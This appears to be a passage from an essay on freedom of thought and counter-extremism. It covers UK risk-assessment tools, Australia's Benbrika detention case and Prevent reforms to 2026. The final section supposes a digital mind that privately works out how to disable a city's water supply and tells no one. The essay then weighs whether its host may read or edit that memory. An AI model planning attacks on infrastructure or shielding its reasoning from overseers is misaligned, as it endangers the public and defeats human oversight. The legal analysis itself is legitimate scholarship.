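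The tool's use outside prison is harder to defend. The Home Office's *Channel* (2012) set out the Vulnerability Assessment Framework, which reused the three dimensions and 22 factors in slightly different words. Channel panels used it to decide whether someone who had committed no crime needed support. The Home Office warned against assuming that someone with these characteristics was, or might become, a terrorist.

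Lloyd and Dean said people had confidence in the framework because it came from the experiences of "true positives", meaning convicted terrorists. But because the developers had no comparison group, this shows only that the factors occur among terrorists, not how common they are among other people. Even if nine in ten convicted extremists had a strong sense of grievance, a teacher would still need to know how many teenagers have one. Prevent Watch (2023) objected that factors designed for convicted offenders were being used to label children as both "risky" and "at risk".

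The Prevent Assessment Framework has since replaced the 2012 framework, but the older list still appears in training material. North East Lincolnshire Council's *Prevent pocket guide* (2025) includes a desire for status, a need for belonging and "feelings of grievance and injustice" among the signs to look for, and notes that there may be no direct evidence of a crime.

### What the Ministry of Justice found

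*The Structural Properties of the Extremism Risk Guidelines (ERG22+)* (Powis, Randhawa-Horne and Bishopp, 2019) acknowledged critics' complaint that the prison service was using the ERG22+ widely although nobody had published a study of its statistical properties. Lloyd and Dean had described their method in 2015, but an outsider could not have repeated their analysis. The Ministry of Justice later published three statistical studies, which partly answered the complaint.

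Powis, Randhawa-Horne and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-rater reliability of the Extremism Risk Guidelines 22+ (ERG 22+)*, tested whether different assessors reach the same answer. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two researchers with long experience of the tool independently rated 50 real cases, and their agreement was 0.93. Then 33 trained practitioners each rated two test cases, a right-wing extremist and an Islamist, and their agreement averaged 0.47 on one case and 0.59 on the other.

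The practitioners agreed least about intent, the dimension closest to whether someone will act. On the first case, experienced assessors agreed more than the others, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.29. Two cases are too few to show how reliable the tool is in ordinary use, and Powis and colleagues thought that better training and clearer definitions would help. But a prisoner seeking parole has reason to worry if his rating might depend on who assesses him.

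Powis and colleagues examined whether the tool's factors belong in three groups. They used the assessments of 171 people convicted of Islamist extremist offences to map the factors, placing those that tended to occur together close to one another. They found five clusters instead of three. Mental health and the factor that combines excitement, comradeship and adventure did not fit into any of them.

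Elliott, Randhawa-Horne and Hambly (2023), in *The Extremism Risk Guidance 22+*, used a larger and more varied sample of 310 assessments. The three-part structure again fitted the data poorly. Splitting engagement into ideological and non-ideological parts improved the fit, but not enough. This matters for freedom of thought because a single "engagement" rating can combine a person's politics with their loneliness or wish for status.

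Elliott and colleagues also judged how much useful information each factor added, and rated nine acceptable, eight doubtful and five substandard. The two weakest factors, mental health and criminal history, did badly on every measure. Criminal history is the only factor that necessarily records past conduct. They cautioned that a weak factor might still be relevant to risk, but recommended that officials improve or remove all five substandard ones.

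The Ministry also paid for a review of the research behind each factor. Silke (2025), in *Factors in terrorist risk assessment*, found very little research on six of the 22 factors. He identified ten other research themes that might lead to new factors or changes to existing ones.

None of this work tested whether the people whom assessors rated as dangerous went on to commit terrorist offences.

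### What the systematic reviews found

The same gap exists for the other tools. *Terrorism, Radicalisation, Extremism, Authoritarianism and Fundamentalism* (Scarcella and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the available assessments and noted the lack of tests of prediction. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the gap remained. Its search of 10,859 records found 20 eligible studies of six tools, with 1,106 participants in all, and none of the studies had assessed people first and then followed them to see what they did.

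In all the studies that compared scores with violence, researchers rated people whose outcomes were already known, often from news reports or public databases. This can make a tool look better than it is. Journalists investigate a murderer's childhood, friendships and grievances in detail, but rarely do the same for an angry man who never hurts anyone. A researcher who knows that someone became violent may also see warning signs in details that would have meant little at the time.

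The TRAP-18, a tool for assessing people who might carry out attacks alone, had the most encouraging result. Its scores had a fairly strong pooled correlation with violence (0.62), but the results varied greatly between studies. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues judged that 14 of the 20 studies had significant flaws in design or statistics and that 10 had too few participants.

They did not recommend abandoning the tools, which they considered useful checklists for planning support. They also cited a 2020 meta-analysis that gives the developers some support, having found that similar factors were associated with radical attitudes and with violent extremist behaviour, and that psychological traits explained more than social background did. The list of factors may therefore be reasonable, but nobody has shown that an assessor can use it to predict what one person will do.

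Their search ended in December 2021, so they could not assess the framework that Channel adopted in 2024. Any claim that this framework predicts terrorism better than its predecessor will need new evidence.

### Why rare attacks produce false alarms

Very few people commit terrorist attacks. When the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait being predicted, is this low, most of the people that even a good test picks out will be harmless.

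Suppose 10 people in a city of 100,000 will carry out an attack, and a test flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity). These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that any extremism tool is this accurate.

The test flags 9 of the 10 attackers and misses one. It also flags 10% of the other 99,990 people, which is 9,999. The police now have a list of 10,008 people, about one in 1,100 of whom will carry out an attack.

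The general formula for the chance that a flagged person is a real attacker is

*sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *b* the base rate. If *b* is tiny, false alarms dominate the result unless *c* is extremely close to 1. For even half of the flagged people in the city to be attackers, the specificity would have to be about 99.99%.

Officials assess people whom somebody has already referred, not whole cities, and dangerous people should be more common in that group. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 referred people are dangerous. The same test flags 90 of them and clears the other 10. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 who are not dangerous. One flagged person in 12 is now dangerous, which is far better than the one in 1,100 for a whole city, but the other 11 are false alarms.

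Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the people the test flags. If the state offers them mentoring that they can freely refuse, 990 unnecessary offers may be justified to reach 90 dangerous people. If it imprisons them, it locks up 11 harmless people for every dangerous one. A government that defends a tool as accurate enough for offering mentoring has not shown that it is accurate enough for imprisoning people.

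### Guidance or forecast

The developers reply that the ERG22+ was never meant to work like a medical test. Lloyd and Dean instructed assessors not to add up the factors, because having ten rather than five does not make someone more dangerous. Each factor is meant to help explain how a particular person came to offend. Elliott and colleagues similarly described the ERG22+ as a tool for clinical judgement and "not a test".

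Lloyd and Dean also explained why it would be hard to prove that the tool predicts reoffending. Very few convicted extremists reoffend. Many of the most serious are serving long sentences, and the authorities closely watch those they release, so a prisoner who would have attacked someone may never get the chance. Lloyd and Dean thought it might be more useful to study how the tool helps officials prevent reoffending than to study only whether it predicts reoffending.

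This is a good answer to critics who fault the ERG22+ for failing to calculate risk accurately. It also fits the tool's use in planning support, since a psychologist can help a prisoner with his need for status without knowing the exact probability that he will carry out an attack. But a parole board has to forecast whether he will be dangerous if released, whatever the assessor calls the document that informs its decision. Defenders can fairly reply that the board must make this decision anyway, and that clinicians have also made mistakes when relying on their judgement alone.

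Ní Aoláin made a broader objection in paragraph 17 of her 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council. She named the ERG22+ and an international tool, the VERA-2R, and complained that both mixed forensic methods, traditionally concerned with mental illness and deviance, with intelligence methods that carried strong ideological and political connotations. Many such tools, she wrote, "function as profiling tools". She listed four dangers:

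- prejudice, politicisation or ignorance may distort the assessment, particularly in multicultural settings;
- the tools may make the people and communities under observation behave unpredictably;
- officials gain wide scope for arbitrary decisions;
- in most places no judge supervises the tools' use.

Her evidence for these dangers was a single 2018 policy paper, and she reported no tests of her own. Still, the poor agreement among British practitioners about intent is consistent with the charge of arbitrariness. Her last point applies to Channel, where no judge approves an assessment. An offender who can challenge his assessment in court is better protected in principle, but a court can test a tool properly only if the government discloses what it knows about the tool.

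### The report that Australia withheld

Under Division 105A of Australia's Criminal Code, a court can keep a convicted terrorist in prison after his sentence ends. The judge must be satisfied "to a high degree of probability" that he poses an unacceptable risk of committing another serious terrorism offence, and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. A supervision order, the alternative, lets him live in the community under conditions. Naylor (2024), in *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code*, recounts how this scheme was applied to Abdul Nacer Benbrika.

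A jury convicted Benbrika in September 2008 of offences relating to his leadership of a terrorist organisation. His 15-year sentence was due to end in November 2020. The government asked for a detention order, and in December 2020 the Supreme Court of Victoria ordered him to stay in prison for three more years.

The government's experts in these cases used the Violent Extremism Risk Assessment (VERA-2R), which, like the ERG22+, guides a professional's judgement. Naylor describes it as a kind of questionnaire that lends credibility to what is still a clinical opinion.

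Benbrika challenged the law in Australia's High Court. He argued that locking up a citizen is punishment, and that the constitution lets a court punish someone only for a crime it has found him guilty of. In 2021 a majority of the judges rejected this, holding that the scheme was meant to protect, because it depended on the risk of future harm and did not punish him again for his old offences. They also noted its safeguards, including the government's duty to disclose information that counted against an order. The ruling concerned the separation of powers, not freedom of thought.

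The government had already failed to use that safeguard. In 2018 the Department of Home Affairs commissioned two researchers, Emily Corner and Helen Taylor, to test the VERA-2R and another tool, Radar. They delivered their report in May 2020, seven months before the detention order. They found that the theory and evidence behind both tools were poor, and that the VERA-2R could not predict the specified risk "with anything other than chance". The department did not give the report to Benbrika or the court.

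Grant Donaldson, then the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, Australia's official reviewer of such laws, learned of the report from Corner's web page and used his legal powers to obtain it. According to *Brandis era terror laws ripe for parody*, in the legal magazine Justinian, the department marked the report as containing "operationally sensitive material", but Donaldson found none. Justinian also cites reporting by Guardian Australia that government experts used the VERA-2R 14 times in these proceedings after the department had received the report.

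Other studies suggest that the tool's main problem is that it poorly predicts what offenders will do, not that assessors disagree. In *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment* (2024), two trained assessors applied the VERA-2R to 50 extremist offenders in Australia and agreed well with each other, but the tool had low predictive validity. Duits and Kempes (2023), in *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, also found good to excellent agreement among researchers who assessed convicted terrorists in the Netherlands, although six indicators had low reliability.

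Benbrika applied for a review of his detention in December 2022, the month after the report became public. A year later Justice Elizabeth Hollingworth released him under supervision. She found that he still posed an unacceptable risk of radicalising others, although the government's expert rated his overall risk as "moderate-low" and his own expert called it tiny.

In her published reasons of June 2024, Hollingworth called the failure to disclose a serious interference with the administration of justice. She rejected the department's explanation as "utterly disingenuous" and found that its staff had understood how damaging the report could be. Somebody had asked the researchers to rewrite it more favourably to the department. AAP's *Peter Dutton referred to national security watchdog* reports that she also revealed the government had held back four other critical reports. She limited the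 supervision order to one year instead of the three the government wanted, partly so that the government would not benefit from its own failure.

Donaldson went further in his March 2023 review and recommended that Australia stop detaining people after their sentences end. As Naylor reports, he asked what should happen if valid evidence about a person's risk of extremist violence did not exist and never could. He thought it significant that Britain, which had suffered worse terrorism, had no comparable scheme. His recommendation was advisory, and the government had not responded to it by November 2024.

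Hollingworth referred the non-disclosure to Jake Blight, who had succeeded Donaldson. Blight replied in the INSLM's *Statement* that the monitor reviews laws and cannot investigate individual officials. The departments involved agreed to appoint an eminent person, such as a former judge, to carry out a preliminary inquiry into the officials' conduct.

In 2025 the Supreme Court of Victoria again examined officials' duty to look for facts that might help the offender, according to 11 St James' *Attorney-General (Commonwealth) v Benbrika (No 2) [2025] VSC 223* (2025). Cosoleto's *MCG terror plot* reported that Justice James Elliott found Benbrika was still an unacceptable risk and ordered him to spend seven more months under supervision and attend a deradicalisation programme during that time.

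Channel would have required Benbrika's consent to such a programme, but the Australian order did not, so his programme raises the issue from Kang's case more directly than Channel does. Australia could distinguish the two cases because a court had convicted Benbrika of leading a terrorist organisation and then found him dangerous, while South Korea singled Kang out for his presumed politics. Benbrika's conviction and the finding that he was dangerous are a good reason to require him to stay away from recruits, but a weaker reason to require him to change his religious beliefs. Whether the programme is lawful under the Covenant may depend on which of these it is meant to achieve.

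## Demands to widen, replace or end Prevent, 2023 to 2026

An assessor can also wrongly clear someone who is dangerous, and Prevent's best-known failures are of this kind. Several people have carried out attacks in Britain after Prevent officials had looked at their cases. Since the Southport murders of 2024, these failures have dominated the argument about the programme. Ministers and public inquiries now mostly ask why Prevent let dangerous people go, though critics still complain that it troubles harmless people.

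### People whom Prevent had already seen

According to The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism* (2026), officials had discussed Ahmed Hassan's case for more than a year and almost closed it days before he detonated a bomb at Parsons Green, London, in 2017. They were also monitoring Usman Khan when he carried out the Fishmongers' Hall attack in 2019. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021, had deceived them through "disguised compliance". The suspect in the Golders Green stabbings of April 2026 had been referred to Prevent six years earlier.

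Axel Rudakubana was 17 when he murdered three girls and tried to murder ten other people in Southport. He had been referred to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021 because of his interest in school shootings and terrorist attacks, according to ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*. Officials closed his case each time, largely because they saw no clear ideology.

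The Home Office's *Prevent Thresholds Review* (2025) reports that an earlier internal review of his case found that staff had mostly followed the policies of the time, but that there may have been an "over-emphasis on the presence of ideology". If so, better training in the existing rules would not have been enough, because the rules, or the usual understanding of them, had led officials to let him go.

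The government also asked Lord Anderson, a barrister and former reviewer of terrorism laws, to examine what Prevent had done about Ali and Rudakubana. In *Lessons for Prevent*, Anderson (2025) noted that both men's schools had referred them years before their attacks, and that Channel had the capacity to address such concerns. The first phase of Sir Adrian Fulford's public inquiry into the Southport case then concluded that poor sharing and management of information was a fundamental problem, and widening Prevent's remit would not by itself fix that.

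Officials have triaged more than 66,000 referrals since 2015, and very few of the people referred are known to have killed anyone. This explains why each attacker stands out much more in hindsight than he did among the other referrals. Ali's case raises a further difficulty. If a man can leave the programme by pretending to have changed his mind, the obvious remedy is to question him harder about what he believes, which takes officials further into the forum internum.

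### Too little attention to ideology, or too much

Before Southport, the main official criticism of Prevent was that it paid too little attention to ideology. In February 2023 the government published an independent review by William Shawcross, a former chair of the Charity Commission. He thought it more humane to divert people from terrorism than to wait and punish them, but argued that Prevent had drifted from that purpose. He also argued that it too readily treated the people it dealt with as victims, and that officials applied a double standard by defining right-wing extremism broadly and Islamist extremism narrowly.

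His best-known figures, as given in The Week, are that Islamist cases made up 80% of live counter-terrorism police investigations but only 22% of Prevent referrals. The two numbers need not match, since the police investigate suspected terrorists while teachers report whatever worries them about a pupil. Still, a gap that large was a fair reason to ask whether staff were missing cases.

The government accepted all of Shawcross's recommendations. As a result, it changed "vulnerable" to "susceptible" in the guidance and set up a unit to handle complaints about Prevent. The review did not persuade his critics. Amnesty International and other rights groups had boycotted it over his past comments about Islam, so he heard little from Prevent's firmest opponents.

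Shawcross and the Southport reviewers could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Staff may hesitate over Islamist ideology and also dismiss a dangerous boy because he has no ideology. The Home Office found signs of both problems in 2025, after holding 17 focus groups. Frontline staff were less confident identifying Islamist extremism than right-wing extremism, partly because they found it hard to tell Islamist extremism from strict interpretations of Islam. A teacher who cannot make that distinction might ignore a pupil who needs help or refer one who is merely devout.

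### Whether a fixation on violence should count

Suppose a 14-year-old boy collects videos of school massacres, admires the killers and has no interest in politics or religion. He may be as dangerous as a boy who admires a terrorist group. But a case can go to a panel only if there is a risk of terrorism, and the legal definition of terrorism requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

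The Home Office's thresholds review tried to fit such boys into the existing law. It said that a fascination with violence could be a sign of susceptibility to terrorism, either because the person had not yet adopted an ideology or because the two interests existed side by side. It therefore recommended telling staff that they did not need to identify an ideology before making a referral or taking a case forward. The review accepted that some violent young men would still fall outside Prevent's remit, because nobody could reasonably believe they were heading towards terrorism.

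Anderson also recommended keeping Prevent open to people with this fascination. In June 2026 the Home Office accepted all his recommendations and pointed to guidance it had issued that February, under which a clear ideology is "not mandatory to make or adopt a Prevent referral".

But guidance cannot change the test in the Act. In Butt's case the Court of Appeal held that the guidance on extremism was lawful provided it covered only extremism that risked drawing people into terrorism. By the same reasoning, a panel that adopted the 14-year-old's case only because he might attack his school would probably be exceeding its powers. The panel would have to believe that he might take up a cause, or that his interest in massacres might lead him to terrorist material. An officer who wants to help him has an incentive to believe this on weak evidence.

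The practical argument for including violent young men in Prevent is that there may be nowhere else to send them. Practitioners told the Home Office that some were referred because other suitable services were lacking. Kate Dixon, a director at the Department for Education, told the Southport Inquiry in October 2026 that the present system was "not working" for schools and called for an expanded one (Lucas, 2026, *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss*).

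In April 2026 Parliament's Home Affairs Committee found that the referral system was unprepared for modern extremism. According to a summary by Russell Webster, who writes about criminal justice, the committee proposed a new triage stage before Prevent, which would pass on only people at genuine risk of being radicalised into terrorism. Under this plan, the boy in the example would get help without anyone having to call him a potential terrorist.

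The government has not chosen between these models. It has set up a taskforce on people fixated on violence, and the second phase of the Southport Inquiry is examining the same issue. In a 12-month pilot in nine council areas, officials held monthly meetings to check that people who left Prevent without being a terrorism concern reached another service. The pilot covered only about 50 cases, while thousands of referrals end this way each year.

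### The case for ending or replacing it

Amnesty International's *This is the Thought Police* (2023) called for the abolition of the Prevent duty. Amnesty argued that the duty relies on a vague idea of extremism, leads professionals to report lawful opinions and affects Muslims most. Despite the title, much of this argument concerns expression, assembly and discrimination, and the subtitle refers to a "chilling effect". The argument is strongest where a professional reports someone for a political or religious view alone. It is harder to apply to a child who shares videos of beheadings, and Amnesty wrote before the Southport attack made such children central to the debate.

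The Bingham Centre, a research institute on the rule of law, convened the Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, Policy and Practice, which reported in November 2025. The commission's proposals were less drastic than Amnesty's. It wanted to move Prevent into a locally led safeguarding system involving several agencies. This would address part of the complaint in II's case, since a child whose referral went first to a social worker might never get a police record. Prevent Watch, which welcomed the report with "cautious optimism", says the commission also asked the Information Commissioner to audit how officials handle Prevent data.

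The commission said that Prevent relied on "a flawed radicalisation model" and that more than 90% of the 58,000 people referred since 2015 had raised no counter-terrorism concerns, according to GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says*. The first criticism resembles Shaheed's point that nobody can predict who will move from extreme ideas to violence.

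The commission's 90% figure seems to include everyone who was referred but not adopted by Channel. Channel adopted an average of 9% of referrals between 2015 and 2024, and in those years the Home Office counted a case as adopted only once the person had consented. The 90% would therefore include people who refused the help a panel wanted to give, people whose cases the police kept because they were too dangerous for Channel, and Rudakubana. Most referrals do end without further action, but a closed case does not prove that there was no cause for concern.

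### The latest figures

On 6 August 2026 the Home Office published statistics for October 2024 to September 2025, the period given in its announcement, *Individuals referred to Prevent*. Henrys's *Hundreds of children under 10 referred to Prevent* reports 10,293 referrals of 9,957 people. This was the highest number of referrals in any 12 months since records began in 2015 and 39% more than in the previous 12. Some outlets, including the Danish newspaper B.T. in *Storbritannien henviser flere til antiradikaliseringsprogram* (2026), reported a 37% rise, apparently because they counted people rather than referrals.

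Children aged 11 to 15 accounted for 3,655 referrals, or 36%. Another 1,379 concerned people aged 16 or 17, and 393 concerned children of 10 or under, so just over half of all referrals were of children. The reasons for referral were as follows:

| Type of concern | Share of referrals |
|---|---|
| No ideology identified | 56% |
| Extreme right-wing | 20% |
| Islamist extremism | 8% |
| Fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks | 8% |
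| Several ideologies, none dominant | 3% |
| Incel (extreme misogyny among men who consider themselves involuntarily celibate) | 1% |
| Left-wing extremism | 0.3% |

Right-wing referrals rose from 1,480 to 2,103 in a year, while Islamist referrals fell from 945 to 860. This widened the gap that troubled Shawcross, although the Home Office still considers Islamist terrorism the main threat and says that Channel adopted more Islamist cases than in the year before.

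The Southport murders probably explain some of the overall increase in referrals. Rennolds (2026), in *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*, reported a particularly large rise from January to March 2025, which Anderson linked to publicity about the murders. Referrals for fascination with violence reached 286 between April and June, then fell to 183 over the summer, when schools were closed for part of the time. Referral numbers measure the concern of teachers and police officers, and only indirectly the number of dangerous people.

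ASIS International reported that panels discussed 2,159 of the cases and adopted 1,810, about 18% of all referrals. Only 56% of people in the adopted cases consented to support, or roughly one referral in ten, so the share of referrals that ends in consent has hardly changed from the old rate of 9%. The 18% figure is higher because it includes people who refused support.

### Children whom Prevent sends back

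The Children's Commissioner for England, Dame Rachel de Souza, used her legal powers to obtain data on the 4,715 referrals of children to Prevent in the year to March 2025. In 71% of them, officials recorded no clear ideology. This group is wider than the "no ideology" category in the official statistics, because she also counted children with a mixture of ideologies and those fascinated by violence.

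De Souza found that 86% of referrals without a clear ideology never reached a panel, compared with 60% of those with one. Officials are therefore much more likely to close a case when there is no clear ideology, but they close most of the others too. Nearly all the school referrals that went back to education had never reached a panel, which De Souza called a "merry-go-round of referral and inaction".

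Her main proposal is to refer every child who might seriously harm others to a local child protection team, whatever the child's motive. Counter-terrorism police would join the assessment where necessary, and Channel would remain available. She would keep Prevent, which she says Britain needs, but her proposal has much in common with what the 2025 commission wanted.

The proposal would make the police less prominent at the start. It would also bring more children under official scrutiny, because its criterion is a risk of violence, not only of terrorism. De Souza says that terrorism is rare while troubled children are common. An assessment that produces many false alarms when used to identify future terrorists might work better for violence in general, which is less rare, but nobody has shown this for the children she describes.

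She found that only 187 children were referred three or more times over ten years, as Rudakubana was. They seem a more manageable group, and officials could look closely at each case without first deciding what the child believed.

### Whether Prevent works

In November 2026 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, praised the way agencies worked together on Channel panels. It also found evidence that Prevent helps the people it supports, but it did not reach its usual conclusion on value for money because any effect on terrorism is hard to prove. There is no record of attacks that never happened, and someone who accepts a mentor and stays peaceful might have stayed peaceful anyway.

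In the headline of its response, Prevent Watch said the auditors had found "no evidence that Prevent is effective". This overstates the case, given what the auditors found about the people who received support. The group had better grounds for saying, on its *Community* page, that the Home Office had done only limited work to evaluate Channel and had delayed some of its own research. Prevent has been a legal duty for 11 years and should have better evidence by now, even if it cannot have proof.

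The auditors also criticised how the Home Office had managed the growth in referrals. They said it had not done enough to understand the pressure on panels, and that there was "little justification" for its underspending. Merrick (2026), in *Home Office halves counter-terrorism Prevent cash for councils*, reported that the Home Office had halved its Prevent funding for councils. According to Prevent Watch, funding for the areas it considers most at risk fell from £9.5 million to £4.4 million in real terms after 2020-21. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has opened an inquiry to follow up the National Audit Office's work.

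These cuts weaken the case for a wider Prevent more than any argument about rights does. The Home Office's thresholds review warned that expansion would need significant investment. Without that investment, panels will have less time for each borderline case and will be more likely to miss a dangerous person or take on a harmless one.

### A commissioner whose reports ministers can withhold

Kiai and others had been asking for independent oversight of Prevent since at least 2016, and the government eventually created an Independent Prevent Commissioner. Anderson first held the post on an interim basis, and Tim Jacques succeeded him in April 2026. Jacques used to be the national lead for Prevent, and critics doubt that he can judge a programme he helped to run. His experience is also useful, because someone who knows how the police close cases will know which files to ask for.

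The Commissioner's terms of reference are a more serious problem than his career. Prevent Watch's *The Home Office marks its own homework* (2026) objects to the new terms, which the Home Office issued that October. They allow the department to have his reports, including his annual report, "delayed, restricted or withheld" if publication would probably harm "the effective functioning of Prevent".

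Ministers have good reason to keep some details out of these reports, such as a child's identity or a police method. Anderson submitted his own report for security clearance and fact-checking, and said the opinions in it were his alone. But the new wording covers much more than security. A well-founded report that Prevent was unfair to Muslim pupils, or that its assessments did not work, might discourage teachers from making referrals, and a minister could call that harm to Prevent's functioning. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Anderson's recommendation that openness should be the default, which the government had accepted four months earlier.

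The 2025 commission wanted to protect the Commissioner's independence by statute. The Home Office has promised to report by the end of 2026 on whether he should have statutory powers, but these would not necessarily make him independent, since an official can have strong powers to demand documents and still need permission to publish his findings. The Home Office has also moved the Prevent complaints unit, which logged critics' social media posts in 2024 and 2025, into his office. Jacques could show his independence early on by explaining what the unit kept and why.

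### What the change does to the charge of policing thought

An older criticism of Prevent was that it singled out people for their politics or religion. That criticism applies less to a programme that looks for an obsession with killing, whatever the cause. The Human Rights Committee's finding for Kang relied heavily on discrimination by political opinion, and a boy whom officials approach because he admires school shooters could not make that complaint. Ministers also do not need Lord Carlile's theory that extremism leads to terrorism to justify an interest in him.

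The Home Office no longer requires an ideology, but a person's apparent beliefs still matter a great deal to what happens after a referral. In the year to March 2025, Channel adopted about 34% of right-wing referrals and 26% of Islamist ones, but only 7% of those with no ideology. Apparent beliefs can also prompt a referral. Prevent Watch cites Holly Passmore, who campaigns against antisemitism and says that two police officers came to her home in 2026, after an anonymous referral, to ask about her links to Israel. Ten years earlier, officers had questioned the 17-year-old with the Palestine badge in much the same way.

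Officials can now take an interest in a wider range of inner states, such as a fascination, a fantasy or admiration for a murderer, even when these form no part of a belief system. Shaheed listed desires and fantasies among the thoughts a state may never punish, and many people have violent ones they never act on. The government can reply that it punishes nobody through Prevent and that teachers can report only what they notice, such as a boy's talk about weapons or the videos he sends to friends. That is a good answer to the claim that Prevent punishes thought, but a weaker one to the complaint that officials are guessing at a child's state of mind from signs that have many innocent explanations.

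The change also has an odd effect on legal protection. A committed Islamist's or neo-Nazi's convictions may well be serious and coherent enough for Article 9 of the European Convention to protect, but a teenager's fixation on massacres almost certainly is not. If the teenager objected to a mentor's questions about it, he would probably have to rely on his qualified right to privacy, because nobody can use the Covenant's broader protection to bring a complaint against Britain to the Human Rights Committee.

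Discrimination may reappear as unfair referrals of disabled or neurodivergent people. About 36% of the people referred in the latest year had a recorded mental health condition or form of neurodiversity, and 18% were autistic. An autistic pupil's intense interests may alarm a teacher as easily as they would a jury. These figures are a reason to check whether a teacher would have reported the same remark from another pupil. They do not prove that staff refer autistic people unfairly, since autistic people might need this support more often, and the Children's Commissioner found that 60% of children's referrals contained no information about such conditions.

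Prevent's largest extension may be online. The Home Office is testing ways to use data from social media and other platforms to find people at risk of radicalisation. It is also working with technology companies to identify people "at risk of engaging with" illegal terrorist content and refer them to Prevent, which would offer them voluntary support before they committed an offence. Voluntary support is much better than prosecution, but under these pilots a referral could begin with what someone reads alone, whereas until now it has usually begun with something the person said or did in front of somebody else.

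## Applying the rulings to a digital mind's reasoning

No court or UN body has ruled on a digital mind, and it is unsettled whether any present AI system could hold rights. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), current systems may matter morally in their own right, but only if either most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong or the systems satisfy them in a non-obvious way. Suppose, though, that one digital mind has the same rights as an adult human.

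The law would still offer a digital mind little certainty. Cambridge University Press' *How does the law protect our thoughts?* (2025), which introduces a handbook, acknowledges there is no consensus on what the right to freedom of thought protects or what "thought" means. The European Court of Human Rights has given British judges no guidance on the right, according to *The Right to Freedom of Thought in the United Kingdom* (2025), and UK law protects it piecemeal. Applying the existing cases to a digital mind therefore means extending decisions that mostly avoided saying what the right protects, even for humans.

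### The researcher and the water supply

A digital researcher runs on a hosting company's servers in England. It has read public reports about a city's infrastructure and works out how somebody could disable the water supply. It may do this out of curiosity, concern about the weakness, or hatred of the city. It keeps the reasoning in its memory and tells no one, but the company can open that memory and read every step.

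A human engineer who worked out the same thing in her head would have committed no crime, and the police would have no way of knowing.

### Freedom in exchange for changed views

Suppose officials learn of the reasoning and cut the researcher off from every network and everyone it talks to. They promise to reconnect it if it gives up its belief that the city's government is illegitimate. The ruling in Kang's case would forbid this, because reconnection is the same kind of inducement as the privileges and parole that South Korea offered. Years of isolation would probably breach the Covenant as well, because the Committee held that a prisoner's presumed opinions could not justify such isolation.

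The case is less helpful if officials ignore the researcher's politics and only demand that it abandon the plan. The clearest ground for the Committee's finding was discrimination by political opinion, and a method of disabling a water supply is not a political opinion. Officials could also bar the researcher from the water company's control systems regardless of its beliefs, since that would restrict only its actions.

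Kang was able to refuse to convert for 13 years, but the company might not need to bargain at all, because it could delete the researcher's reasoning or political beliefs overnight. Kang's case does not cover this. Shaheed came closer in his 2021 report, which discussed the "modification" of thought by directly altering brain chemistry or function. Unlike coercion, modification works whether or not the victim is aware of any threat, and he said it may violate Article 18 of the Covenant if the person has not given free and informed consent. One of his examples was optogenetics, which might one day use light to remove human memories. Editing a digital mind's memory would have the same effect, so his argument applies fairly directly, though the report is only advisory.

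### Whether a memory is a record

Since *R v G*, a section 58 conviction has required control and knowledge of a record, but not a terrorist purpose. If the researcher's memory is a record, the researcher could commit the offence just by drawing the inference and remembering it.

The literal argument for this reading is that the memory is data on a disk, and the Act covers electronic records. The argument against it is that the researcher would be guilty even though it had done nothing but think. A man who discovers a bomb-making manual on his laptop can delete the file, but the researcher could comply only by erasing part of its mind. The Human Rights Act requires judges to read statutes compatibly with Convention rights where they can, so a court that accepted the researcher's rights would probably decide that its memory was not a record.

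Separate notes that the researcher might keep in files and consult later are a harder case. Shaheed gave a similar example when discussing whether thought can extend outside the head, noting that some people with dementia use a smartphone as a substitute for memory. McCarthy-Jones, in *The state can read your mind*, argues that exploratory, unfinished writing on a device deserves the same absolute protection as thought. By that test the researcher's rough working would be protected, but finished instructions for somebody else to follow probably would not. English law does not make this distinction for humans, who can already commit the offence by writing working instructions in a private notebook.

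If the notes or the memory did count, the researcher would need an objectively reasonable excuse. The Act names academic research as one, so a researcher studying water security for a university should be safe. If the researcher had only been curious, a jury would have to decide whether curiosity was a reasonable excuse.

The company might also knowingly possess the record once its staff had read and understood the reasoning, because the same data is on its servers. It would presumably have a reasonable excuse while reporting the matter to the police, but a weaker one if it did nothing. This reading of section 58 would therefore encourage companies either to report everything they found or to avoid looking.

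### Proof of intention

Parliament or a foreign legislature might instead make it a crime for a digital mind to work out how to attack infrastructure. The two French decisions have no legal force in Britain, but they provide a good argument against such a law. France's Constitutional Council required a terrorist intention and did not accept sympathy with a website's ideology as proof of it. The researcher's reasoning doesn't prove such an intention either, because people need to understand a weakness whether they want to repair it or exploit it.

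Even proof of intention might not be enough. The French offence of individually preparing an attack also required the suspect to have at least looked for dangerous objects, which the researcher has not done.

However, the Council relied on freedom of communication, and the researcher has communicated nothing, although it did receive information when it read the public reports. It would be odd for the law to protect that reading and not the conclusion, but a French judge might have to find another constitutional ground to protect the conclusion.

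A requirement to prove intention is meant to protect suspects, but it could also give officials a reason to search a digital mind if they can read it. Police usually infer a human suspect's intention from his purchases, messages and movements, so they have to wait for some conduct. They could look for a digital suspect's intention in its memory without waiting for it to act.

### Challenging a monitoring rule in advance

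Suppose the government orders every hosting company to scan the memories of the digital minds it runs for plans to attack infrastructure, and the researcher objects before anyone has scanned its memories. Butt's Convention claim over the Prevent guidance failed largely because he could not show that the guidance had directly affected him. An English court would likewise ask the researcher to show that the order had directly affected it.

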